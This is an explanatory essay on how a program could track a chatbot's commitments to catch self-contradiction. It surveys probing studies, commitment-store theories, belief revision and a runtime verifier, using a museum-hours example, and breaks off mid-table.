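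People's judgments also contradicted the theory in one case. The theory predicts that a continuation such as "He also feeds it" is unacceptable after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", because the donkey is no longer accessible. But people liked the continuation better there than after "John owns a donkey, and he beats it." The researchers suggest that people read the new sentence as if it were still inside the conditional. If so, a program that followed the textbook rule would misinterpret ordinary speakers.

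The models had more trouble with double negation. All six correctly favoured "The farmer owned a cow" over "The farmer didn't own a cow" before a sentence about "it". But three struggled to favour "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" over the plain negation, and the two 8-billion-parameter models preferred the negation. Adding "in fact" to the next sentence hardly changed people's preferences. It helped most models with double negation, but it also made all six favour "didn't own a cow" over "owned a cow".

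The word "either" had a similar effect. The models reliably favoured "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" over unacceptable alternatives. Removing "either" doesn't change the meaning, but without it the models preferred the sentence to "There was no manuscript, and it was hidden by the librarian" at a rate near chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on particular words where people relied on structure.

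This is good evidence about those six models, but they are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The study couldn't include GPT-4o because its interface didn't provide the necessary probabilities. The study also didn't ask any model to write out a box, which a larger model might do correctly even if its probabilities were uneven.

### Looking for the record inside the model

A developer could avoid building boxes if the model already maintained something like them internally. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for such a record in two language models, BART and T5. The texts described either beakers of coloured liquid or rooms in a text-based game. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe classified each statement about the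 situation, such as "the chest contains a key", as true, false or unknown.

For T5, the probe got the full state of an entity right for 75.5% of entities in the beaker texts and 96.9% in the game. It recovered the complete situation in only 14.3% and 53.8% of cases, because a single wrong entity makes the whole situation count as wrong. A baseline that assumed nothing had changed got 62.7% of the beaker entities right. Li and colleagues also found that editing the internal representations changed the models' generated text in predictable ways, which suggests that the models used them. But Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster later found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

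Newer models are much better at answering questions about where things are. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave people and models short stories in which characters moved objects. People's accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2% in the simplest stories to 65.0% in the hardest they read, whereas Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100% throughout. However, people had only 40 seconds to read each story, and only the objects' locations changed.

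A model can answer such questions without keeping a running record. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then add, remove or move objects. At the end of each text, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question was about. Probes that had to locate any mentioned object, whichever box the question was about, were right less than 30% of the time. The model seems to gather the facts about one box when the question arrives. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reported a similar pattern in Gemma and Llama models, which mostly kept the original contents of two boxes and applied a swap only when answering.

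Tang and colleagues also found that the models marked a removed object as gone everywhere, not just from one box. They therefore predicted that the models would make mistakes when an object was removed from a box it wasn't in. For example, if the hat is in Box 3 and the text contains an instruction to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly treated it as gone from Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%.

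In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) ran the closest test to the museum problem, studying eight models in booking conversations where users sometimes changed their requirements. After a change, probes could still read the old value at the point where the user first gave it (87–90% accuracy) and the new value at the point where the user gave that (89–94%). But a probe at the point where the model was about to act was only 48–58% accurate at telling which value was current, when guessing would give 50%. In the museum conversation, a developer with similar probes could find both "closed" and "open", which are already in the transcript, without learning which one is current.

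The same researchers could still reliably read from internal states which kinds of requirement were active, such as a price range or an area. They built a controller that used this information to correct a model's database queries but took the values from the user's words. The controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1%.

It's harder to turn an internal state into something a person can read. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that translates part of a model's internal activity into words. In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, probes on the full internal state identified who did what to whom almost perfectly. Probes on the part that translates into words did worse than probes on a random part of the same size. A reader might therefore see "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" without learning who treated whom. Similarly, the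 words "museum", "café" and "closed" would be no use to a contradiction detector without some indication of which place is closed.

Training a probe also requires known correct answers, as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. To train one for the museum conversation, a developer would need many similar conversations labeled with the correct records, and therefore would already need a way to produce those records. Outside developers also usually can't see the internal states of commercial models.

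A successful probe may still not describe the model's behaviour. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) stresses that being able to decode information doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Legible Failures* (2026), when models gave the wrong answer about which obligation belonged to which person or thing, a probe could often recover the right one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probe accuracy and output accuracy changed differently during training. A commitment is public, so if a model's internal state encodes "closed" but it replies "open", it has committed itself to "open". Even a perfect readout of the internal state would not record that commitment.

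Writing the fact down can help more than finding it inside the model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested models on artificial texts in which they had to recall a value from much earlier. Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly when the value was far from the question, but 399 when the researchers restated the correct value nearby. The researchers knew the correct value, whereas a program would have to extract it from the conversation and might restate a mistake.

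## Third view: each speaker has a separate list of commitments

The context set and the box both keep a single store for the whole conversation, which is a problem when the user doesn't accept what the model says. Suppose the model says the museum is closed on Mondays, and the user replies, "I thought the museum was open on Mondays." If that reply is an objection, the model's claim doesn't enter the common ground. If the model then says, "You're right, it is," it contradicts its earlier claim, but a program that tracked only the common ground would miss the contradiction.

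On the third view, the record should include a list of commitments for each speaker. A claim goes on a speaker's list as soon as the speaker makes it, and it stays there even if the hearer disagrees.

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed such lists around 1970 and called them commitment stores. He wanted them, much as a developer would, because a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a store of earlier statements to check each new one against. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe built on the idea in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, which sorts dialogues into six types, such as persuasion and negotiation, and examines when a speaker may take back a commitment.

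The linguist Christine Gunlogson brought the lists into the study of grammar in 2001. On Gunlogson's account, a declarative sentence with falling intonation mainly adds its content to the speaker's list. In *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions*, Farkas and Bruce (2009) object that a speaker who asserts something also presses the hearer to agree. If speakers only made their commitments public, a clash between two lists wouldn't matter to anyone, yet people usually point out disagreements as soon as they notice them.

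### Farkas and Bruce's four components

Their system therefore keeps both the lists and the common ground, and adds a store of open issues and a store of expected outcomes.

| Component | Contents |
|---|---|
| $DC_X$, the list for speaker $X$ | Claims that $X$ has made and that the others have not all accepted |
| $cg$, the common ground | Claims that everyone has accepted, plus shared background knowledge |
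| The Table | Sentences that still need a response, with their meanings, the latest on top |
| $ps$, the projected set | The common grounds that would result from settling the open issues in the expected way |

In their main example, Anne says to Ben, "Sam is home." Call this proposition $p$. The sentence goes on top of the Table, and two other components change:

$$DC_A' = DC_A \cup \{p\} \qquad ps' = \{\,s \cup \{p\} : s \in ps\,\}$$

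The primes mark the new versions, and $ps'$ leaves out any inconsistent set. Anne is committed to Sam's being home, and the conversation is heading towards a common ground that includes this. The common ground doesn't change yet, because Ben still has to respond.

If Ben accepts the claim, $p$ goes on his list too. Once a claim is on every list, it moves from the individual lists to the common ground, and the sentences it settles leave the Table. Ben can accept by saying "Yes, he is", by nodding or by saying nothing, although Farkas and Bruce regard silence as the weakest sign of commitment.

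If Ben replies "No, he isn't", his list gains $\neg p$ and the Table gains a second sentence. The only projected common ground already contains $p$, so adding $\neg p$ makes it inconsistent, and the projected set is then empty. Farkas and Bruce call this a crisis. One speaker can end it by retracting, or they can agree to disagree.

The printed formula for denial needs correcting before anyone implements it. It makes the denier's new list the *other* speaker's list plus the denial, so anyone who denied a claim would also be committed to it. In *The Grammar of Polarity Particles in Romanian*, Farkas gives the correct rule, which adds the denial to the denier's own list.

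If Anne instead asks "Is Sam home?", nothing goes on her list, and the projected set contains one common ground with $p$ and another with $\neg p$. Ben's "No" eliminates the first and leaves the second, so there is no crisis. Romanian marks this difference with the particle *ba*, which a speaker can use to contradict the statement that someone is home, but not to answer "no" when asked whether they are.

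### The museum conversation with separate lists

The model's first reply puts three claims on its list and three sentences on the Table. The user then responds to the first sentence, about Monday closing, although the sentence about the café's opening hours is on top. In Farkas and Bruce's system, a denial has to address the top item. They note that the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg orders open issues more loosely and that their own short examples don't need the extra flexibility. Chatbots often give long answers, so a developer would need Ginzburg's looser ordering.

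The user's own commitment is also unclear. In *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation*, van der Leer (2026) compares "The buffet is open" with "I believe that the buffet is open". The second is weaker because it commits the speaker only to having a belief, not to the buffet being open. The user's remark, "I thought the museum was open on Mondays", is weaker still, because taken literally it commits the user only to having once believed this.

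So there are three ways to process the remark. The table shows where the claims about Mondays end up after "You're right, it is", assuming the model has withdrawn nothing.

| What the user's remark does | Model's list | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the closure with surprise | open | closed |
| Objects to the closure | closed | open |
| Only reports an earlier belief | closed, open | neither |

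In the first case, the user accepts "closed", which moves it into the common ground, and the model's last reply then adds "open" to the model's list. In the second case, the user objects, which adds "open" to the user's list. The model's reply adds "open" to the model's list too, so "open" moves into the common ground while "closed" stays on the model's list. In the third case, the user hasn't taken a position, and both claims stay on the model's list.

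The model's wording counts slightly against the third case. Farkas and Bruce observe that people say "You're right" in response to assertions but not to ordinary yes/no questions, because a speaker can only be right about something they have claimed. The model replied as if the user had claimed that the museum was open.

However the program processes the remark, "closed" and "open" both appear somewhere in the model's list and the common ground taken together. Farkas and Bruce count a speaker as coherent only if everything the speaker is committed to is consistent:

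$$DC_X \cup cg \not\models \bot$$

A tracker needs this definition of self-contradiction because it identifies the speaker at fault and gives the same answer whether or not the user ever accepted the closure. The test must include the common ground because claims leave the individual lists once they are accepted. In the first row of the table, for example, the model's own list contains only "open", which is consistent by itself.

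As with the context set, the test catches the earlier clash over the café only if the shared background includes the rule about cafés inside closed museums.

A developer would still have to adapt the system. For example, a claim in the common ground no longer shows who made it, so a program that tells the model "you said this" needs a separate record of who said what. That record could be kept in the common ground itself, since Farkas and Bruce follow Stalnaker in holding that every speech act also adds to the common ground the fact that it took place, although they leave this out of their formulas.

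Treating silence as acceptance is riskier. Suppose the user mentions that the museum is next to the station, the model answers a different part of the message, and ten turns later it gives directions that put the two a mile apart. If silence counts as acceptance, the model has contradicted itself about something it never asserted. A developer could reasonably mark such claims as ones the model only didn't dispute, and give a milder warning when the model contradicts them.

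Farkas and Bruce also don't specify how to test for consistency. They assume some underlying logic that determines which claims follow from which, so the program still needs a solver or something like it.

### Two coherent speakers who disagree

Now suppose the user writes more firmly, "No, it's open on Mondays," and the model repeats that it is closed. The projected set is empty and the conversation is in crisis, but neither speaker has contradicted themselves, because each one's commitments are consistent. A detector that looked only for a crisis could not distinguish this disagreement from self-contradiction, which can also empty the projected set. For example, the model's three opening claims empty it if the café rule is part of the background. The coherence test can tell the two cases apart because it checks each speaker's commitments separately.

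If the model and the user agree to disagree, both sentences leave the Table, while "closed" stays on the model's list and "open" stays on the user's. Neither is in the common ground, so the model can't then take the closure for granted by saying, for example, "Since the museum is closed on Mondays, come on Tuesday." But the model is still committed to its claim, so it contradicts itself if it later tells the user that the museum opens on Mondays. A program that stored only the common ground would miss that contradiction.

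The test depends on knowing when a claim has been removed from a list. If "You're right, it is" counts as a retraction, "closed" is removed from the model's list and the model is coherent again. Farkas and Bruce set retraction aside as too complicated for their paper. They also don't cover which other claims should be removed along with the withdrawn one, and the fourth view starts from that question.

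### Recording that someone vouched for a claim

The linguist Manfred Krifka gets a similar result with a single record by changing what goes into it. In *Assertions and Questions in Commitment Space Semantics* (2016), he writes $S \vdash \varphi$ for "$S$ publicly vouches for the truth of $\varphi$". An assertion always adds $S \vdash \varphi$ to the record. It normally adds $\varphi$ too, but the speaker can cancel the second addition, as in "Believe it or not, I won the race."

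Krifka's record is a sequence of states, and earlier states are never deleted. When the model asserts that the museum is closed, the first new state adds "the model vouches for 'closed'" and the second adds "closed" itself. If the user objects, the program appends a copy of the first new state, which records that the model vouched for "closed" but does not include "closed". The program can then add the user's commitment to "open" without a contradiction.

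The notation also distinguishes two kinds of agreement. A reply of "Okay" from the user adds the claim itself to the record, and a reply of "Yes" also records that the user vouches for it. A developer could treat silence like "Okay", which would solve the problem of the museum and the station.

A solver given these formulas directly would report no contradiction. "The model vouches for 'closed'" and "the model vouches for 'open'" can both be true, since a careless speaker can vouch for incompatible things. The program therefore has to collect everything that one speaker vouches for and test the contents together, which is Farkas and Bruce's condition again.

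Krifka's full theory also represents what may come next. A commitment space contains the current state, called the root, and its possible continuations, which are later states that extend it. An assertion narrows the space to the continuations that include the new commitment. Some moves remove continuations without changing the root. For example, "I don't promise to come" adds no commitment, but it rules out continuations in which the speaker promises to come. A chatbot makes the same kind of move when it outputs "I'm not saying the museum is open on Mondays." If its next reply is "The museum is open on Mondays", a list of its commitments would contain nothing inconsistent with the new reply, but the commitment space would already exclude it.

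A speaker must go back to an earlier state before making a move that the space excludes. Van der Leer objects that this treats all unexpected moves alike. A hearer who rejects someone else's claim is uncooperative, but a speaker who breaks their own commitment does something worse and less expected. Van der Leer's own logic represents the two separately. A developer has the same reason to separate them, because users will often disagree with a chatbot and those disagreements shouldn't be flagged as self-contradictions.

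### What commitments are for

The philosopher Bart Geurts holds that people communicate mainly to share commitments and only secondarily to convey beliefs. As van der Leer explains Geurts's account, commitments are useful because others can plan around them. For example, a tourist who reads that a museum is closed on Mondays can book for Tuesday, and can complain if the information was wrong.

On this theory, a tracker shouldn't drop claims merely because they are old. Geurts distinguishes commitments that end, such as a promise to be home by noon, from ones that don't. A commitment that comes from an assertion lasts indefinitely by default, so the model's claim at turn 1 still binds it at turn 12, assuming a language model can have commitments at all. Geurts also treats a commitment as owed to a particular hearer. On that account, a chatbot that tells one user "closed" and another "open"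 has given at least one of them wrong information, but it hasn't broken a commitment to either.

Alex Lascarides and Nicholas Asher add that speakers commit themselves to how their claims are connected, as well as to the claims. As Farkas and Bruce describe the theory, each participant has a structure of linked segments instead of a flat list of separate propositions. Suppose the model outputs, "The museum is closed on Mondays. The guards have that day off." Most readers will take the second sentence as the reason for the first. If the model later adds that the city ordered the closure to save energy and that the guards' schedule had nothing to do with it, both original sentences can still be true. The model has contradicted only the link between them, which a flat list doesn't contain. To catch this, a program would have to infer unstated links, and it could easily infer the wrong ones.

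Hints raise a similar problem. Van der Leer uses the familiar example of a professor whose reference for a student mentions only the student's nice handwriting. The professor lets everyone know that the student is unsuitable but can still deny having said so, and on most commitment theories is not committed to that claim.

Witnesses use this gap. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, collected cross-examinations from three American criminal trials. In one, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many states and courts had refused to accept him. He answered, "No state has ever refused to accept me as an expert." Pressed about courts, he conceded that part of his testimony had been rejected in one case. His first answer suggested a clean record, but a list of his commitments would contain only the claim about states, which is consistent with his second answer. A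 tracker that logs only what speakers assert will miss this kind of evasion, but if it also logs what they suggest, it will flag contradictions with things they were careful not to say. Farkas and Bruce compromise by putting the suggestion on the Table, separate from the literal claim, so that the other speaker can challenge it.

Zheng and colleagues also asked language models to judge how much each answer helped or hurt the witness. Larger models' judgments were closer to those of human judges. Models trained to reason at length often did worse, particularly at identifying answers that hurt the witness, and had difficulty with witnesses who contradicted themselves. This is a reason to be cautious about having a language model keep the lists, at least when a speaker is being evasive.

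### Levinson's objection

All of these theories explain a speech act by how it changes a record. Levinson (2026), in *Why speech acts can’t be reduced to matters of context change*, argues that this is backwards, because a speech act is an action and a set of propositions only records the state of the conversation after someone has acted. Similarly, a baseball score shows how many runs a team has without explaining what a bunt is for. Levinson adds that speech acts vary a great deal, including between cultures, and that they belong to larger plans that unfold over a conversation. Adding J. L. Austin's classic theory of speech acts to the record doesn't help either, because that theory treats each act too much in isolation and draws too little on the study of real conversations.

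Some recent work suggests that records can cover more than Levinson allows. Tarnowski, in *Non‐assertoric Moorean speech acts*, treats every kind of speech act as a proposal to update the common ground. This would explain why "I promise to come, but I don't intend to" sounds wrong, since its two halves are proposals for incompatible updates. Krifka (2022), in *Adjacency pairs in common ground update*, extends the approach to greetings, offers and commands. McDonald, in *Reimagining Illocutionary Force*, addresses the worry about isolation by arguing that the speaker and hearer jointly settle which act an utterance performs.

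But the best reply here is to concede the point, because a contradiction detector can work without a theory of what speech acts are. It has to track which commitments are in force after each one, and Levinson agrees that a record can do this.

The objection still matters at an earlier stage, because a program has to recognise an act before it can update anything. Harris, Fogal and Moss, in *Speech Acts*, note that someone who says "He should be here by now" could be making an assertion, telling someone to fetch him, assigning blame or making a threat. The user's remark about the museum is a milder case of this ambiguity, and the table above shows that different readings produce different lists. Levinson (2016), in *Speech acts*, lists how people recognise speech acts among the field's core puzzles.

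### Language models that keep commitment stores

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a debating platform that has to solve this puzzle at every turn. The platform follows Henry Prakken's 2006 formal system for persuasion dialogues and keeps a commitment store for each debater. After each turn, a language model labels every sentence as one of six moves, and further prompts update the speaker's store.

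| Move | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adds the claim |
| Since (gives a reason) | Adds the reason |
| Concede | Adds the opponent's claim |
| Retract | Removes the speaker's own claim |
| Why (asks for a reason) | None |
| Question | None |

A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

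The researchers ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Two models debated each other in 144 of the debates, a person debated a model in 36, and two people debated each other in 12. The researchers ranked the debaters in two ways. For the first ranking, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker, and all nine systems finished above every student. The second ranking used wins and losses under the formal rules. In that ranking, a student came first and four more were in the top ten, while the two systems that readers had found most persuasive came 13th and 14th.

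Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well. The formal ranking is weak evidence for that because it mostly measures who gives in, so a debater that contradicted itself in every turn but never backed down could not lose. Each model also judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, as the researchers acknowledge, and some systems had instructions that ranked those two moves as the least persuasive. The study was exploratory, had no significance tests, and used models from 2024 and 2025.

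For a developer of a contradiction detector, the labelling matters more than the rankings. The researchers tested it on 60 sentences, 10 for each move. They scored the models with macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, gives each move equal weight and has a maximum of 1. All three models scored about 0.60 to 0.62. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" moves with other questions, which is harmless here because neither changes a commitment store. When the researchers left out both kinds of question, GPT-4o scored about 0.74 to 0.76 on the four moves that do change a store. That is still a lot of errors for a record that carries each mistake forward, and a test without questions couldn't show how often the model would mistake a question for a claim.

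Robinson and colleagues did not check whether the finished stores matched what the debaters had said. Their program also does not test for contradiction. Before adding a claim, it uses a language model to check whether the store already contains that claim or something "semantically similar", and discards the claim if so. "The museum is open on Mondays" and "The museum is closed on Mondays" differ by one word. If the model judged them similar, the program would discard the second claim, which a detector would need to find the contradiction.

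Even with perfect labels, the program would miss the contradiction in the museum conversation. The model's opening sentences are claims, so "closed" goes into its store. "You're right, it is" agrees with the user, so the right label is "concede", and "open" goes in as well. Each sentence can have only one label, so the same reply can't also count as a retraction and remove "closed". The store would then contain both claims, but the program would give no warning because it never runs the consistency test that Hamblin wanted a store for.

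## Fourth view: the record must store the reasons for each claim

A list of commitments shows which claims are in force, but some of those claims may depend on others. If the model withdraws "The museum is closed on Mondays", a program has to remove that claim and then work out which other claims to remove. On the fourth view, the program can do this only if the record also stores the reasons for each claim.

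### Why a context set can't support retraction

Let $p$ be "The museum is closed on Mondays" and $q$ be "The café is closed on Mondays". Abe asserts $p$ and then $q$. Bob asserts $p$ and then "If $p$, then $q$". Before either speaks, there are four worlds, because each place could be open or closed on Mondays.

For both of them, $p$ leaves a context $D$ with two worlds, the ones where the museum is closed. Abe's next claim leaves only the world where the café is closed too. Bob's conditional has the same effect, because $D$ no longer contains any worlds where $p$ is false:

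$$D[\text{if } p \text{ then } q] = D[\text{not } p] \cup D[p][q] = \varnothing \cup D[q] = D[q]$$

So Abe and Bob end up with the same context set. Now both withdraw $p$. Abe still holds that the café is closed, which leaves two worlds. Bob holds only the conditional, which leaves three, since it excludes only the world where the museum is closed and the café is open.

Any retraction rule that uses only the context set and the withdrawn claim must give the same result for Abe and Bob, because those inputs are identical for both, and that result is wrong for at least one of them. Saving a copy of the context before each update doesn't help, because both conversations pass through the same three contexts.

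The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) has a similar example, in which Abe and Bob have beliefs about whether a party supports a steel subsidy ($p$) and whether one of its members will vote for it ($q$). Bob's second belief there is "$p$ if and only if $q$". When they learn that $p$ is false, Abe still expects the member to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects the member not to. A theorist can use the same context set for both men by assuming that they have different priorities about which beliefs to give up. But the program would then have to store those priorities as well as the context set.

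The third view's separate lists pass this test, because Abe's list contains $q$ and Bob's contains the conditional, but they fail a slightly harder one. Suppose one chatbot outputs "The museum is closed on Mondays, so the café is closed too." Another has the café's timetable and outputs "The museum is closed on Mondays, and the café is closed too." Both are committed to $p$ and $q$. If both withdraw $p$, only the chatbot with the timetable still has grounds for $q$, but a plain list of the two claims doesn't show this.

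Reasons also matter when the record is consistent. Suppose the model in the museum conversation had added "So come on Tuesday" to its first answer. Once it openly concedes that the museum opens on Mondays, the reason for that advice is gone, and a tourist who would have preferred Monday would want to know. A consistency test can't find this error, because the museum is also open on Tuesdays and the advice contradicts nothing on the record.

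### Giving up as little as possible

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. Its guiding idea is minimal change, meaning that someone who gives up one belief should not lose others unnecessarily. To remove $p$ from a set of beliefs $K$, the theory takes the largest subsets of $K$ that don't imply $p$, selects the best of them, and keeps whatever the selected subsets have in common. This operation is contraction, written $K \div p$. To revise $K$ with a new belief $p$, the theory contracts by the negation of $p$ and then adds $p$:

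$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

AGM assumes that $K$ contains everything that follows from it, so Abe and Bob still have the same set. The correct results for Abe and Bob both satisfy the theory's basic postulates, so the selection step has to choose between them. Later theorists therefore applied contraction to belief bases, which contain only the sentences that someone holds without deriving them from others. Abe's base is $\{p, q\}$ and Bob's is $\{p, p \to q\}$, and removing $p$ from each gives the right answer.

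In the museum conversation, the base contains the model's three opening claims and the background rule about cafés. Suppose the program treats "You're right, it is" as a revision with "open on Mondays". Only one of the largest subsets, the rule plus the two claims about the café, avoids implying "closed on Mondays". Adding "open on Mondays" to that subset gives a consistent record in which the museum and the café inside it are both open.

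The theory is less decisive about the earlier clash over the café. Before the model's last reply, the base is inconsistent, and removing any one of its four sentences would repair it. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that general laws usually outrank single facts. This ranking favors keeping the rule but doesn't determine which of the three claims to remove. The base at least still contains all four sentences, like a contradictory box in the second view.

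The most disputed part of AGM is the recovery postulate, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost with it. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source states that she had a child. Under the postulate, the reader should again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel. Contracting a belief base doesn't have this consequence.

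A belief base still has no links between its sentences, so it can't distinguish between the chatbot that inferred $q$ and the one that read it in a timetable.

### Recording justifications

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) stores the reasons for each claim as justifications. Each justification lists the claims that jointly support another claim, and a claim stays in force as long as all the claims in at least one of its justifications are in force. When a program withdraws a premise, the system checks every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims, and drops those that no longer have such a justification.

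For the chatbot that inferred the café's closure, $q$ is justified only by $p$ and the rule about cafés, so removing $p$ also removes $q$. The other chatbot keeps $q$ because the timetable separately justifies it. In 1986 Johan de Kleer developed a variant that labels each claim with the sets of assumptions that would support it, so a program can keep several alternatives open at once.

People building memory for language-model agents have recently returned to this idea. *PACMI* (2026) describes itself as a truth maintenance system for memories in natural language. It keeps old records after a retraction, because a replaced record still correctly answers questions about the past. A contradiction detector needs the same policy. If the program deleted "closed" when the model withdrew it, the user could no longer find out that the model had made the claim.

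### Hard and soft updates

Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how information changes what people know and believe, can keep possible worlds and still allow changes of mind. In *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision* (2008), Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets build on models that rank worlds by plausibility. A person believes whatever is true in the most plausible worlds. A hard update removes worlds, as updates do in the first view. A soft update only reranks them, so a later update can bring a demoted world back to the top.

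There are several kinds of soft update. A lexicographic upgrade with $p$ ranks every world where $p$ is true above every world where it is false, and otherwise leaves the order alone. A conservative upgrade moves only the most plausible $p$-worlds to the top. The difference matters for Abe and Bob. In the table, $pq$ is the world where both places are closed, and a bar over a letter means that place is open. All four worlds start out equally plausible.

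| Kind of upgrade | Abe's ranking after both claims | Bob's ranking after both claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | $pq$, then $\bar{p}q$, then $p\bar{q}$, then $\bar{p}\bar{q}$ | $pq$, then $\bar{p}q$ and $\bar{p}\bar{q}$ tied, then $p\bar{q}$ |
| Conservative | $pq$, then $p\bar{q}$, then $\bar{p}q$ and $\bar{p}\bar{q}$ tied | The same as Abe's |

Now both men learn that the museum is open on Mondays. After lexicographic upgrades, the most plausible world for Abe is $\bar{p}q$, so he still believes that the café is closed. Bob has a tie between $\bar{p}q$ and $\bar{p}\bar{q}$, so he has no view about the café. Both results are right. After conservative upgrades, Abe has the same tie as Bob and wrongly loses his belief about the café.

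So a ranking can preserve a difference that the set of worlds loses, but only if the developer picks the right upgrade. Even then, the ranking doesn't store reasons. If the program updates only on $p$ and $q$, the two chatbots that assert them get the same ranking, and both keep $q$ after learning that the museum is open.

### A verifier that stores supports

*Grounded Continuation*, by Qisong He and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, combines all of these tools in what they call a runtime verifier. It checks whether a proposed reply still rests on claims in good standing. A language model, the Interpreter, reads each utterance and labels it with one or more of eight operations. An ordinary program then applies the operations to a dependency map with four parts:

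$$\mathcal{D} = (\mathcal{M}, AF, Cm, Dep)$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is a set of worlds ranked by plausibility. $AF$ contains a record for each claim, the attacks between records, and a label marking each record as active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. $Cm$ lists each speaker's public commitments, as in the third view. $Dep$ links each record to the records that support it.

The table shows the eight operations, with examples adapted to the museum.

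| Operation | Example | Main effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The museum is closed on Mondays." | Adds an active record with no supports |
| Hypothesize | "So come on Tuesday." | Adds an active record and links it to its supports |
| Support | "The website gives the same hours." | Adds the evidence to a claim's supports |
| Undermine | "But the website lists a Monday tour." | Adds an attack and weakens an active claim |
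| Revise | "I was wrong about Mondays." | Marks the claim as abandoned |
| Expand-awareness | The first mention of a café | Adds a new proposition |
| Resolve | "Agreed, it's closed on Mondays." | Marks the claim as resolved |
| Question | "Is it open on Mondays?" | Adds an open question but no commitment |

To check a reply, the program starts from the record for the reply's claim, follows the support links to every record they lead to, and tests each label. Let $S$ be the set of records labelled active or resolved, and $Dep^*(\alpha)$ the record $\alpha$ together with everything it rests on, directly or indirectly. The reply is grounded if and only if

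$$Dep^*(\alpha) \subseteq S$$

The program follows the same links backwards to find what a retraction affects. It collects the records that cite the withdrawn claim $\beta$, then the records that cite any of those, and stops when it finds no more:

$$X_0 = \{\alpha : \beta \in Dep(\alpha)\} \qquad X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \{\alpha : Dep(\alpha) \cap X_k \neq \varnothing\}$$

The researchers prove that this finds exactly the records with a chain of links to $\beta$. They illustrate it with a scripted discussion in which a team chooses software for shared editing. The decision depends partly on the assumption that nobody has confirmed plans for documents that people edit for months. When that assumption fails, the map flags the decision for review. It doesn't reopen the options the team rejected because of a six-week deadline, since the deadline hasn't changed.

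### The museum conversation in the map

Suppose the model's first answer ends with "So come on Tuesday. Book the ten o'clock tour that day." The Interpreter should label the claims about the museum and the café as observations, which have no supports. "Come on Tuesday" rests on "closed on Mondays", and the advice about the tour rests on "come on Tuesday".

The Interpreter could label the user's "I thought the museum was open on Mondays" as a question, which leaves "closed" active, or as an attempt to undermine "closed", which weakens it. Under the second label, "closed" is no longer in good standing, although the user has offered no evidence beyond an old belief. To keep its answer, the model would then need a new record for the same claim.

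If the Interpreter reads "You're right, it is" as revising "closed" and observing "open", the map works as intended. "Closed" becomes abandoned, and the program finds that both pieces of advice depended on it and reports them without changing their labels. If the model later repeats the advice about the tour, the check traces that advice back through Tuesday to "closed", stops there and flags the reply.

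But the reply doesn't mention the earlier claim, and the verifier's rules count an implicit restatement of the same fact with a new value only as another observation. "Closed" and "open" are then both active, so the verifier would pass a reply that repeated either one, as well as the advice about the tour. The researchers prove that the active records never conflict, but they define a conflict as an attack that the map contains, and no operation has added one here.

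The ranked worlds don't help either. Both observations are hard updates, so together they eliminate every world. The grounding check doesn't use the worlds, so this doesn't affect it.

The contradiction about the café shows the same limit, even though the labels there are not in doubt. All three opening claims are observations with no supports, and each passes the check on its own. Well-supported claims can still be inconsistent with each other, and a developer would need to add something like a solver to detect this.

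Two other features would cause trouble in a chatbot. The verifier treats a reply as ungrounded if no record matches its claim, so it would flag new information, such as the price of a ticket, unless the program had already added a record for it. It also requires every support on a claim's list to remain in place, so each added support is another whose withdrawal would make the claim ungrounded. If the model supports "closed on Mondays" with the museum's website and then with a leaflet, withdrawing the leaflet makes the claim ungrounded even though the website still supports it. Doyle's system avoids this by keeping alternative justifications separate.

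### What the verifier's tests measured

The clearest results come from a benchmark that gives a model a long series of numbered facts. Later facts in the series replace 35–40% of them. Many of the facts are false in the real world, such as India's capital being Grosseto, so a model can't answer from general knowledge. Single-hop questions need one current fact, and multi-hop questions need several in a chain. *Grounded Continuation* reports the accuracy of five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, using the benchmark's own structured updates instead of the Interpreter.

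| What the model reads | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
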